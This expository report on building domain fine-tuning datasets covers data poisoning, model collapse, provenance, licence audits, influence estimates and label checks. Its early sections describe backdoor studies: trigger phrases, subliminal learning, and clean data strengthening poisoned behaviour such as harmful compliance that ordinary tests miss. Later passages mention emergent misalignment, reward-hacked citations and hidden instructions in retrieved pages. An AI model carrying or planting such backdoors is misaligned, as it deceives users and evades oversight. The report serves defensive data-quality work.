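One likely reason is that the share of bad examples matters only among examples the model treats as similar. If the trigger phrase occurs nowhere else, gibberish follows it every time, however much clean text the model also sees. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples. This may offset the additional clean text. A false claim about a common drug is different because the model also sees many true statements about that drug. It sees few about an obscure clause, so domain data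 may be easier to corrupt than general medical text.

Both studies mainly concern pre-training, where there is too much text for anyone to read. A team that fine-tunes on a few hundred documents can read them all. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing assistants, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, a given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 harmless examples as among 1,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, so ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor.

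Neither study followed a planted web page through to a domain model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic later training, and further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors. In a domain pipeline, a generator model also rewrites the page as questions and answers. Rewriting might remove a trigger phrase, but it would probably preserve a false exposure limit, because the generator is meant to extract such limits.

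Retrieval also exposes models to malicious pages. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, medical guidance from 2026, warns that a retrieved page can contain hidden instructions that change a model's behaviour. It describes this risk as often more pressing than poisoned training data for systems already in use.

### When clean examples strengthen bad ones

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that leaving doubtful pages in a dataset and adding many good ones can make matters worse. In their experiments, poisoned examples that had little effect alone created a backdoor once mixed with similar clean examples.

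In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German words but carried a statistical trace of the model's instructions, a phenomenon called subliminal learning. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The model trained on the mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

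Longer training does not explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. The effect also appeared in three settings without subliminal learning. The table gives the rates when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured | Without clean examples | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists for "Michael" | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
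| Outdated bird names for "Michael" | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading test, under a special instruction | Gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of digits with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The last row comes from a small image classifier and the others from Qwen3-8B. The misalignment result is the weakest because the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same instruction.

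Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together. Training alone cannot show which of them goes with German, and the model mostly links German to the task. Clean lists for other users show that the task does not go with German, which leaves the name. A simple regression model expresses the idea:

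$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

$L$ is the share of the behaviour that the model shows when the trigger appears in conversation. $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

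With the team's values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.06 even with the matching clean data. The team chose these constants for illustration, so the formula explains the pattern but cannot predict a safe number.

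The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Replacing half of them weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, or 0.5% of the data, for the backdoor to work. When the share of poisoned data was very low, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again.

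The language models were small, and the team poisoned the data on purpose, so it is unclear how often this happens by accident. But domain datasets can have the same structure. Suppose 500 pairs come from a fan manufacturer's website and all mention its brand, while thousands of similar pairs from other sites do not. The clean pairs could teach the model to show the manufacturer's slant only when a question mentions the brand.

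A dataset with a low share of bad data can therefore still be unsafe. Adding clean data sometimes helps, but it can also do nothing or strengthen a backdoor. Removing a suspect source is more dependable, if the team has recorded which examples came from it. Even if the team tests each batch of data separately, it also needs to test the model trained on the final mixture, using prompts with features peculiar to each source, such as a brand name or a standard opening phrase. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing sources, but have not tested whether this works.

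### Machine-written pages and model collapse

The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Pew Research Center found signs of machine writing on over a third of the web pages that had appeared since the release of ChatGPT. Such pages may be accurate, but one danger for a dataset builder is that they look like independent confirmation. If a model wrote ten pages about solvent limits from the same outdated summary, their agreement on 50 ppm would add no evidence beyond the summary itself.

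A slower danger arises when each generation of models trains on text produced by earlier ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that using such text indiscriminately causes lasting defects, beginning with the loss of rare content. They called this model collapse and demonstrated it in language models and two simpler kinds of generative model.

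Repeated sampling alone can remove a rare topic from the data. Suppose a dataset has 100 answers about solvent limits, one of which concerns spray booths. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new answers, each with a 1% chance of concerning spray booths. The chance that none of them does is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If each later model trains only on the previous model's answers, a topic that disappears cannot return. The chance that spray booths are gone rises to about 53% after two rounds and 73% after five.

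Nothing in this example favours common answers. The share of spray-booth answers rises in some repetitions and falls in others, so the average over many repetitions stays at 1%. But in any repetition where the share reaches zero, it stays there.

Real systems also tend to favour likely text when they generate, which speeds up the loss of variety. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a bell curve whose expected width shrinks by a constant factor each round. With a factor of 0.9, about 35% of the original width would remain after ten rounds.

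### Keeping the original data

The usual reply is that collapse comes from discarding the original data. If each round keeps the original 100 answers and adds new ones, the model can still learn from the spray-booth answer. The review *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* (2026) cites experiments by Kazdan and colleagues in which replacing real data reliably caused collapse, while accumulating synthetic data alongside it could keep performance stable. In a May 2026 announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*, researchers at King's College London suggest that a single data point from the outside world could be enough to prevent collapse. Even if that prevents a general breakdown, one outside example about workshops would not preserve a limit for spray booths.

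*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the reply. It shows mathematically that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the conflict comes from differing definitions of model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites eight, ranging from any increase in error over training on real data alone to the disappearance of rare cases. Keeping the original data can prevent a runaway decline but still leave a model worse than one trained only on real data.

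Other researchers have tried changing the training itself. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* whose method and main result match those of the *ForTIFAI* preprint. The method, truncated cross-entropy, skips every token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. A model tends to give especially high probabilities to text it generated, so skipping high-probability tokens reduces the influence of its own output.

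Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested this over six stages with two models of about a billion parameters. At each stage, the model rewrote all the earlier data and the team added new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 17%. The abstract reports that the method tolerates over 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapse, but the paper's conclusion gives 1.7. The 2.3 figure is based on how long one model stayed above 75% on a test of facts from its training text.

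The other results are less impressive. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama trained on Wikipedia text with the new method was already 3.3 points ahead before it saw any synthetic data. After five rounds of synthetic data, both versions had lost about 13 points and the lead had shrunk to 2.7. But on the test of facts, the lead grew from 0.8 points to 2.2.

Overall accuracy can also hide the effects of self-training. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers and repeated this five times. Accuracy on a separate test barely moved, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Users tend to rely on confident answers, so this drop matters more than the average suggests.

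The growing confidence was avoidable. If a model trains on exact samples of its own output, the pushes on its parameters cancel on average, because its probabilities always add up to one:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0$$

Sumit and colleagues traced most of the rise to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a common sampling setting that discards unlikely words. In a single run without either, the variety of the model's output stayed flat. This is consistent with the sampling example, in which rare topics vanish by chance even though there is no drift on average.

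Filtering by confidence is a less certain remedy. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues from theory that a model can prevent collapse by keeping only outputs it is confident about. But in one run by Sumit and colleagues, such a filter made the model more overconfident.

### Labels from documents and repeated self-training

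A team avoids this loop when its generator writes labels from a standard, because the generator goes back to the standard for every dataset. It takes the spray-booth limits from clause 6.2 each time. In the sampling example, this is like drawing every new set from the original 100 answers, so the chance of missing the spray-booth answer stays at 37% for each set instead of climbing to 73%. The team can reduce that chance by requesting a label for every clause. The generator can still misread a clause, but the mistake need not carry over to the next dataset.

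This protection requires the content of the label to come from the document; real inputs alone are not enough. *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord* describes a medical imaging project in which researchers normally correct their model's outlines of the spinal cord by hand before training on them again. When they repeatedly trained without these corrections, so that each new set of labels for the real scans came from the previous model, the new model underestimated the cord's average cross-section in all six types of scan.

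Domain datasets can enter the same loop. In Industrial-Instruction, about a fifth of the answers came from the generator's memory instead of the attached document. A team might also use its fine-tuned model to write the next dataset, or collect web pages that an earlier version of the model wrote. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* recommends keeping a permanent set of real examples out of training. For the solvent standard, these could be questions about rare cases, with answers that an engineer has checked against the clauses. If a new model does worse on them than the previous model, the team can return to the documents before using the new one to write more labels.

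## Provenance: recording, losing and checking where an example came from

A team that discovers a bad source must know which labels came from it before it can remove them or rewrite them from a better document. Many datasets lack this information, and it is hard to recover later.

### The parts of provenance

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines lineage as the record of where data came from, how it changed and where it went, and provenance as lineage plus who created the data, under what authority and with what rights. The table divides the provenance of a training label into four parts, using "The limit is 20 ppm" from the invented solvent standard as an example.

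| Part | What the record should contain | What a team can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Clause 6.1, its publisher, and the person or model that wrote the label | Find other labels from the same source |
| Edition | The 2025 edition, any corrections, and the download date | Find the labels to update when the limit changes |
| Changes | The extraction software, page splits, prompt, edits and filters | Tell an error in the source from one made later |
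| Rights | The terms for the standard, the generator model's output and the dataset | Decide whether it may use, share or sell the label |

The book also treats whether data can be trusted as part of provenance. For training labels, it is better to keep the two separate, because a complete record can trace a label back to a false statement.

### What a trace proves

Whether a label can be traced doesn't determine whether it is true, so one could conclude that a team should spend its money on checking answers instead of documenting their sources. Once an engineer has compared a label with clause 6, knowing where the number came from doesn't make it any more certain.

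Provenance records become valuable once someone finds an error. Suppose 400 labels in a dataset of 20,000 come from a page with a misprinted table, and a reviewer checks a random 5% of the dataset. The reviewer will see about 20 of the 400. If the dataset includes each label's source page, the team can use those 20 to find the other 380. Otherwise the team can correct the 20 but has to search for the rest, and it may use the same page again in its next dataset.

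Origin alone may be a poor guide to which examples are useful for training. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, had a small Qwen model write 160 passages about financial risk, retrained it on half of them and repeated this for three rounds. One rule for choosing the half kept the passages whose generator was hardest for a classifier to identify. Another kept those that were most predictable to a separate model. The model got worse at predicting human-written text at almost the same rate under both rules, and random selection did about as well. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference, and the classifier guessed origins from style rather than from a provenance record.

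### From NIST's PDFs to a 2.6-million-example collection

Hugging Face is a site for sharing datasets and models, where a page called a dataset card describes a dataset. Two of these cards show how provenance can get lost as people reuse data.

The chain begins with ethanolivertroy's *NIST Publications*, a set of 596 cybersecurity PDFs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dated 1977 to 2025. They are listed on the dataset card under CC0, which people use to give up their own rights in a work. The sample code on the page loads the files from the ethanolivertroy account, but the page is under a different one.

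According to the card, the PDFs yielded 530,912 training examples, about 890 per document. The card names the software that extracted the text but describes the next step only as "Training Data Preparation", with no mention of who or what wrote the examples.

About 268,000 examples credited to that training set reappear in *Cybersecurity Q&A Dataset v2* (2026), a collection of 2,621,468 examples. Its card lists eleven models trained on the collection. Here too, the sample code loads the data from a different account.

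The collection's card lists the NIST training set as MIT-licensed and the whole collection as Apache 2.0. These labels are compatible with the CC0 label on the PDFs, because anyone may reuse CC0 material and license their own questions and answers about it under MIT. An Apache 2.0 collection can contain MIT-licensed parts if it keeps their notices.

The card's licence entries for material from MITRE, a US non-profit, are harder to reconcile with MITRE's own terms. The card lists two MITRE catalogues, ATT&CK (attack techniques) and CWE (software weaknesses), under CC BY 4.0, a standard Creative Commons licence that requires attribution. But MITRE's *Terms of Use* for each catalogue require every copy to include MITRE's own licence and copyright notice. The card lists the largest part of the collection, almost two million examples from NIST's vulnerability database, as public domain. That database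 builds on CVE records, and MITRE's *Terms of Use* for CVE also require MITRE's copyright notice in every copy.

The CC0 label on the PDFs is also broader than NIST's own terms. NIST states that its employees' works have no copyright in the United States, but it reserves foreign rights and warns that third parties may hold copyright in some publications. It also grants a free worldwide right to reprint its own works, so the practical risk is probably small for most of the PDFs. But whoever compiled the PDFs can't use CC0 to waive an outside author's rights.

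A user can therefore check the declarations in the cards against the publishers' terms, and the PDFs against NIST's copies. Tracing an individual example to its origin is much harder, because the format described in the collection's card contains only the messages of a conversation and has no field for the source document.

The card also does not explain why only about half of the 530,912 NIST examples appear in the collection. The counts for the collection's sources add up to only about 3,000 more than its total after deduplication, so removing duplicates between sources explains little of the gap of roughly 263,000. The builder may have removed duplicates within the NIST set, filtered it or used an earlier version.

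The cards also don't show whether the two pages are authorised copies, pages under old account names or something else. The collection's card is only second-hand evidence that the NIST training set's author chose the MIT licence.

Suppose one of the eleven models gives a superseded rule about passwords. Its user can trace the model to the collection, and from there to the NIST training set as one possible source. To trace the rule further, the user would have to search the text of the examples and then the PDFs. Even after finding the faulty example, the user may not be able to tell which other examples came from the same document.

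### Missing and wrong licences

Licence labels are unreliable well beyond this chain. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, audited 1,858 datasets widely used for fine-tuning and compared the licences it found by hand with the labels on three sites (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). The last three columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts and cover only the datasets that a site labelled as available for commercial use.

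| Site | All datasets: no licence shown | "Commercial" label confirmed | "Commercial" label, but no licence found | "Commercial" label, but non-commercial or academic use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 38% | 35% | 26% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 89% | 9% | 2% |

A "commercial" label on Hugging Face was therefore wrong or unconfirmed more often than not. Mahari and colleagues put the share of datasets with too permissive a label at 29% on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Those figures include restricted datasets for which a site showed no licence, so they don't measure how often a visible label is too permissive.

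Contributors often caused the errors by applying the licence for a project's code to its data. The auditors found many of the missing licences by searching papers and project pages, which cut the share of datasets without a licence from about 70% to 30%.

OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing models, and the auditors treated this as a non-commercial licence. They acknowledge that the terms may not bind people who obtained the output from someone else. This choice matters for the count of restricted datasets because 45.5% of them were synthetic, compared with under 14% of the others.

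The Initiative later extended its work to speech and video in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, 2025). *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) followed permissive licences from datasets to models and then to applications. These licences, such as MIT, allow almost any use but require people to pass on the licence text and copyright notice. Of the 1,015 datasets labelled with one of these licences, 96.5% lacked the full licence text. Among models trained on datasets that had both the text and a copyright notice, only 28% kept the notice.

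A second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset, a model and an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. A few popular datasets caused much of this, since a single dataset can start thousands of chains.

Licence restrictions on a dataset rarely carried through to the application. Share-alike licences, which require derived works to keep the same terms, applied to the dataset in 15,678 chains but to the application in only 739 of them. Permissive licences carried through in 95.1% of cases, but this is weak evidence of careful record-keeping because developers tend to choose a permissive licence anyway.

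These figures describe labels, and losing a label doesn't always breach copyright. US courts decide case by case whether training on copyrighted material is fair use. The audit covers only models whose publishers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

How a company obtained its data can matter legally even when the training is lawful. Jewitt and colleagues cite *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

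### Supposedly human work

An origin record can also be complete but false, for example if it credits a person with text that an AI wrote. OpenAI uses contractors to improve its models. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies had dismissed several of them for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes people when it confirms a case.

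The report relies largely on a few anonymous contractors and doesn't estimate how common the practice is. Much of the work it describes is rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies, so it doesn't show how often people secretly generate domain labels. But a contractor who writes answers about building codes can also save time by generating them.

Internal instructions described AI-detection tools as unreliable. Reviewers were told not to use them and to look instead for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Armstrong's results seem to contradict the claim that detection is unreliable, because a classifier separated generated from human text almost perfectly, even after another model had rewritten the generated text. However, the generated texts were summaries and the human texts were paragraphs from company filings, so the classifier may have learned to tell those two kinds of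 document apart. The experiment also didn't test AI drafts edited by hand, which a contractor might submit.

A practical precaution for domain data is to have annotators cite the exact clause that supports each answer. A contractor can still generate the answer with a language model, but a reviewer can check it against the clause either way.

### What to record with every example

A correct citation can still misstate where a label came from. Suppose one generator copies "20 ppm" from clause 6.1. Another writes the same sentence from memory, and a script later adds clause 6.1 as the reference. The two records have the same text and citation. If the team later finds that it extracted clause 6 incorrectly, it needs to regenerate the first label. For the second label, it needs to check the script's match and anything else that generator wrote from memory.

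In *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, Chang and Zhu (2026) use a similar example to argue that a record must distinguish between "generated from" and "matched to". Once a dataset has lost this distinction, no analysis of the stored examples can recover it. The table adapts their recommendations for synthetic data to the solvent standard.

| Field | Entry for a label |
|---|---|
| Source file | Publisher, web address, download date, archived copy and hash |
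| Passage | Edition, clause and extracted text |
| Relation to the passage | Generated from it, or matched to it afterwards |
| Author | A person, or an exact model version with its prompt and settings |
| Changes | Versions of the extraction and filtering code, and any later edits |
| Checks | Who or what checked the label, against which document, and the result |
| Rights | Terms for the source and for the generator's output |
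| Use | The dataset versions and training runs that included the label |

The exact model version is easy to overlook. Chang and Zhu audited 113 synthetic recordings of Japanese care workers handing over to colleagues. Every recording had a linked transcript and checklist, but the team had logged the generator models under general aliases, which a provider can redirect to a newer version. One checking prompt also had no version number. The team could therefore show which items belonged to each dataset, but not exactly how it had produced them.

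### Hashes, archives and edition lookups

A file hash is a short string that software computes from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single character gives a completely different string, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. A hash can't show whether a file is correct or what changed. If a publisher re-exports the PDF of a standard with a new date stamp, the hash changes even though the standard is the same. Storing a second hash of the extracted text helps distinguish such changes from changes in wording.

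The metadata described on the NIST card contains a title, a web address, a file path and whether the download succeeded, but no hash. The card provides a script that downloads "fresh copies", which may no longer match the files the training examples came from. Keeping an archived copy avoids this problem, if the team has the right to do so. This is especially useful for web pages, because their owners can change a figure from 50 ppm to 20 ppm without changing the address.

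Some publishers make edition lookups easy. NIST gives each version of a publication its own permanent identifier, and newer PDFs may contain a button that links to the version's current status. NIST also separates errata updates, which can't change substantive technical information, from revisions, which can. A team could therefore prioritize rechecking labels after a revision. This approach wouldn't be safe for every publisher, because some corrections, like the one to Directive 2002/15/EC, change the rule itself.

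Dataset cards are useful summaries, but they can't replace records for individual examples. Mahari and colleagues' software generates cards from structured metadata, so people don't have to write each summary by hand and users can filter datasets by source or licence. Any errors in the metadata will also appear in the card.

Cryptography can protect a record from later changes but can't correct errors in it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is about proofs that tie a training run to recorded data without revealing the data. The paper calls such verification "hollow" without credible claims about the data. A valid proof could show that a team trained its model on a particular file of solvent limits, even if every limit in the file was out of date.

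Reconstructing missing records from the text alone works only under favourable conditions. Armstrong trained a classifier to identify which of seven models had written a passage. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 53.1% after another model had paraphrased them and 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Dataset builders often rephrase their examples, which may destroy this evidence.

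### Tracing an answer back to training data

Even good records of where each training example came from don't show which examples caused a particular answer. Methods for estimating this are called training data attribution.

The simplest approach is to search the training data for text that matches the answer. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds long word sequences that an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models shares with the model's training text, which is possible because the institute publishes that text. A match is good evidence that the model encountered the wording, but not that the wording caused the answer. "The limit is 50 ppm" may occur in hundreds of documents, and the model may have learned the number from a differently worded one. The search will also miss a source the model has paraphrased.

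A team can also train the model to cite its sources, by attaching an identifier to each document during training and then fine-tuning the model on answers that end with the right identifier. But the model generates the citation in the same way as the rest of the answer, so the citation can be false and needs to be checked. For example, models cite the wrong articles of less familiar laws when they answer from memory. With retrieval, the team can at least tell which passages the model was given, although the answer may still misrepresent or ignore them.

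Influence estimates aim at the causal question. An influence estimate predicts how some behaviour of the model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Let $w_m$ be the weight of example $z_m$ in the total training loss, $\ell$ the loss on that example, $\theta^*$ the trained parameters and $\phi$ a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of answering "50 ppm". The basic formula is

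$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*, z_m).$$

The last factor is the gradient of the example's loss, which gives the direction and strength of the example's push on the parameters. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total training loss, and the same push moves the parameters less in directions where that loss curves more sharply. The first factor converts the resulting change in the parameters into a change in the model's behaviour.

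Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, its estimate of a limit, and each label $z$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ to the loss. With three labels of 20 and one of 50, training sets $\theta$ to their average, 27.5. The second derivative of the total loss is 4, and the slope of the loss term for the label of 50 is $27.5 - 50 = -22.5$. If the behaviour being measured is the estimate itself, the influence of that label is $22.5/4$, or about 5.6.

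The formula therefore predicts that removing the mislabeled example would lower the estimate by about 5.6, to 21.9. Retraining without that example gives 20, a drop of 7.5. The predicted drop is too small because the formula is exact only for tiny changes in an example's weight, and removing an example is a large change.

For language models with billions of parameters, $H$ is far too large to calculate and invert directly, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it often hasn't. Scores for single examples can mislead when examples overlap. If five labels repeat an outdated limit, removing one may change little even if removing all five would correct the answer. The most convincing test is to remove the supposedly influential examples, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes.

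### Which bad advice does the most harm

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on emergent misalignment, the harmful behaviour on unrelated questions that can follow training on bad advice. They used Wang and colleagues' sets of wrong advice about cars, careers and education. After fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples from one set, they estimated how much each example contributed to misaligned answers to 44 general questions.

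They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, 12 times for each method of choosing which examples to remove. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a model that detects harmful content. The table gives approximate results for career advice.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random fifth | 45% |
| The most influential fifth | 40% |
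| The least influential fifth | 55% |
| The fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful | Little change |
| The fifth that WildGuard rated least harmful | 47% |

The influence scores are informative, since removing different fifths of the same dataset moved the rate of misaligned answers in opposite directions. They are less useful as a remedy, because the rate was still 40% after the team removed the worst examples.

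Small selections had larger effects. Training on a chosen 5% of the examples produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while training on a less influential 5% still produced them about 20% of the time. The less influential examples also taught the bad advice itself less well. After training on only the least influential fifth, the model gave bad answers in the original field slightly under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on everything. The scores may therefore partly measure how strongly an example teaches the task.

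The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong. This fits Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' finding that answers the model strongly disbelieves cause more misalignment. But these qualities correlated only moderately with influence, and choosing examples by them changed the misalignment rate less than choosing by influence did. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation for why some examples matter more.

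Training examples that harm one model may not harm another. Influence scores from repeated training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own.

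Nearly all the tests used only bad advice, so these experiments don't show that influence estimates can find a few false exposure limits in a mostly correct dataset. When half the advice was good and half was bad, WildGuard told the two apart better than influence estimates did. But WildGuard might miss an outdated limit, since common safety filters missed most of the harmless-looking false answers in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' tests. Influence estimates could still help a team that has already seen a wrong answer choose which labels to inspect first.

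### What disclosure laws require

Users of a model usually have neither the training data nor the parameters, so they depend on what its developer publishes. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), the summary covers twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted, private or synthetic material. The law also requires a disclosure for fine-tuning that materially changes a system's performance, so it can apply to a domain model offered to the public in California.

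The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. This mainly affects the companies behind base models. A team that fine-tunes one of those models on a few thousand labels is less likely to have to publish one.

Early disclosures give little detail. Orr describes OpenAI's as a list of broad categories, such as publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets and synthetic data. Copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included. The AI developer xAI challenged the Californian law, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI has appealed.

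Outsiders can check some provenance claims without the developer's help. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) offers three methods for testing whether a classifier, text generator or chart came from synthetic data. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) aims to let data owners find out whether someone fine-tuned a model on their data, but warns that the same technique may expose private information. Neither kind of test can show which edition of a standard a label came from.

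Orr argues that even a much more detailed list of a dataset's contents would be insufficient, because it would not show why and how people chose them. Documentation written afterwards tends to turn a series of improvised decisions into a tidy account. In a domain dataset, these decisions include where to split a page and which answers to leave unchecked. A summary could truthfully list the 2025 solvent standard as a source but omit that the generator received clause 6.1 without the exception for spray booths.

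A list of contents would still be useful. If it included the 2014 edition, an engineer could see at once that the model might give the wrong limit. But to find the missing exception, the engineer would need either a record of how the team made each label or a direct check of the answers.

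## Checking labels for accuracy

Provenance records help a team find related errors once it has found the first one. Checks differ in what they compare a label with. Software can look up a term or clause number in the standard, a model or a person can compare the label with its source passage, and an expert can compare it with the current rule. Statistical methods use only the other labels and a model's predictions.

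### Looking terms up in the standard

A lookup gives the most certain result. If a label cites clause 6.4 of the solvent standard and the standard has no such clause, the citation is wrong. A short script can find every such case.

IES4, the UK government's Information Exchange Standard for defence and security data, suits this approach because it has a fixed, machine-readable vocabulary. Tesseract Academy's *Teaching an open-source LLM a government information standard* is the developer's own account of fine-tuning Qwen3-Coder-30B to turn plain-English scenarios into IES4 data. Software checked every term the model generated against the published vocabulary. The share of invented terms fell from 93.7% before fine-tuning to 1.0% afterwards, and the share of outputs with no invented terms rose from 0% to 88.6%.

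The training labels were also built from the vocabulary. According to fabsssss's Hugging Face model card, *Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B*, software assembled 1,589 sets of IES4 data from real terms and then wrote a description of each. Because the data came first, the labels could not contain invented terms. A language model paraphrased some descriptions, and the team discarded any paraphrase that lost a name or a year.

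An output can use only real terms and still be wrong. For example, if a scenario says that Smith phoned Jones, an output that uses the correct IES4 terms but makes Jones the caller would pass the lookup. A second check tests whether each relation connects the right kinds of thing. It would reject a bank that attends a meeting as a person, but it would miss the swap between Smith and Jones because both are people.

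The fine-tuned model scored 95.5% on this second check, and the untuned model 93.2%. According to the card, the untuned model's score is inflated because it invented most of its terms, which left little for the check to examine. A pass rate therefore means little unless we also know how much of the output the check covered.

The results were much weaker on scenarios from the government's own sample data, where 30% of the fine-tuned model's outputs contained only real terms. Tesseract Academy's *An open language model for IES4 data* describes attempts to repair such outputs with a later version of the model. The share was 27% at the first attempt, 45% after software flagged the invalid terms, and 82% after it also suggested the nearest real terms. These figures match 3, 5 and 9 out of 11, so the test may have had as few as 11 scenarios. Suggesting real terms also makes the lookup easier to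 pass, even if the suggested term has the wrong meaning.

Most standards are written in prose, so less of a label can be checked by lookup. A script can confirm that clause 6.1 contains "20 ppm", but it would also pass a label that wrongly applies this limit to spray booths. Passing a format filter, such as those in Industrial-Instruction, is even weaker evidence that a label is accurate. Lookups can also match the wrong thing. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic verifier searched for references that models had cited. A manual check of 20 references it had marked as real found that only 12 were correct.

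### Testing each claim against its passage

In a support check, the checker, usually a judge model, splits the answer into atomic claims and compares each one with the source passage. Suppose the answer says that workshops must stay below 20 ppm, averaged over eight hours, and must keep their readings for five years. The source passage, clause 6, supports the limit and the averaging period but only recommends keeping the readings. A checker that judged the answer as a whole could easily miss that the third claim is unsupported.

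For *LLMpedia* (2026), a human expert reviewed a judge model's verdicts on claims, using the same evidence as the judge. The expert agreed with 88–94% of the "supported" and "insufficient evidence" verdicts. The most common disagreement was over whether the evidence contradicted a claim or didn't mention it. A team that only wants to remove unsupported labels can ignore this distinction, because it would remove the label in both cases. The distinction matters for repairing the pipeline, since a contradiction suggests a misreading and an unmentioned claim suggests an invention.

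The check also needs a complete passage. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from South Korean fire-safety law. A user asks how to measure the floor area of a storey with an open corridor, to find out whether it counts as a "windowless floor". The correct answer is to measure to the centre lines of the walls, but this rule is in a building decree, and the article that defines windowless floors only refers to it. A checker with only that article would find no support for the answer.

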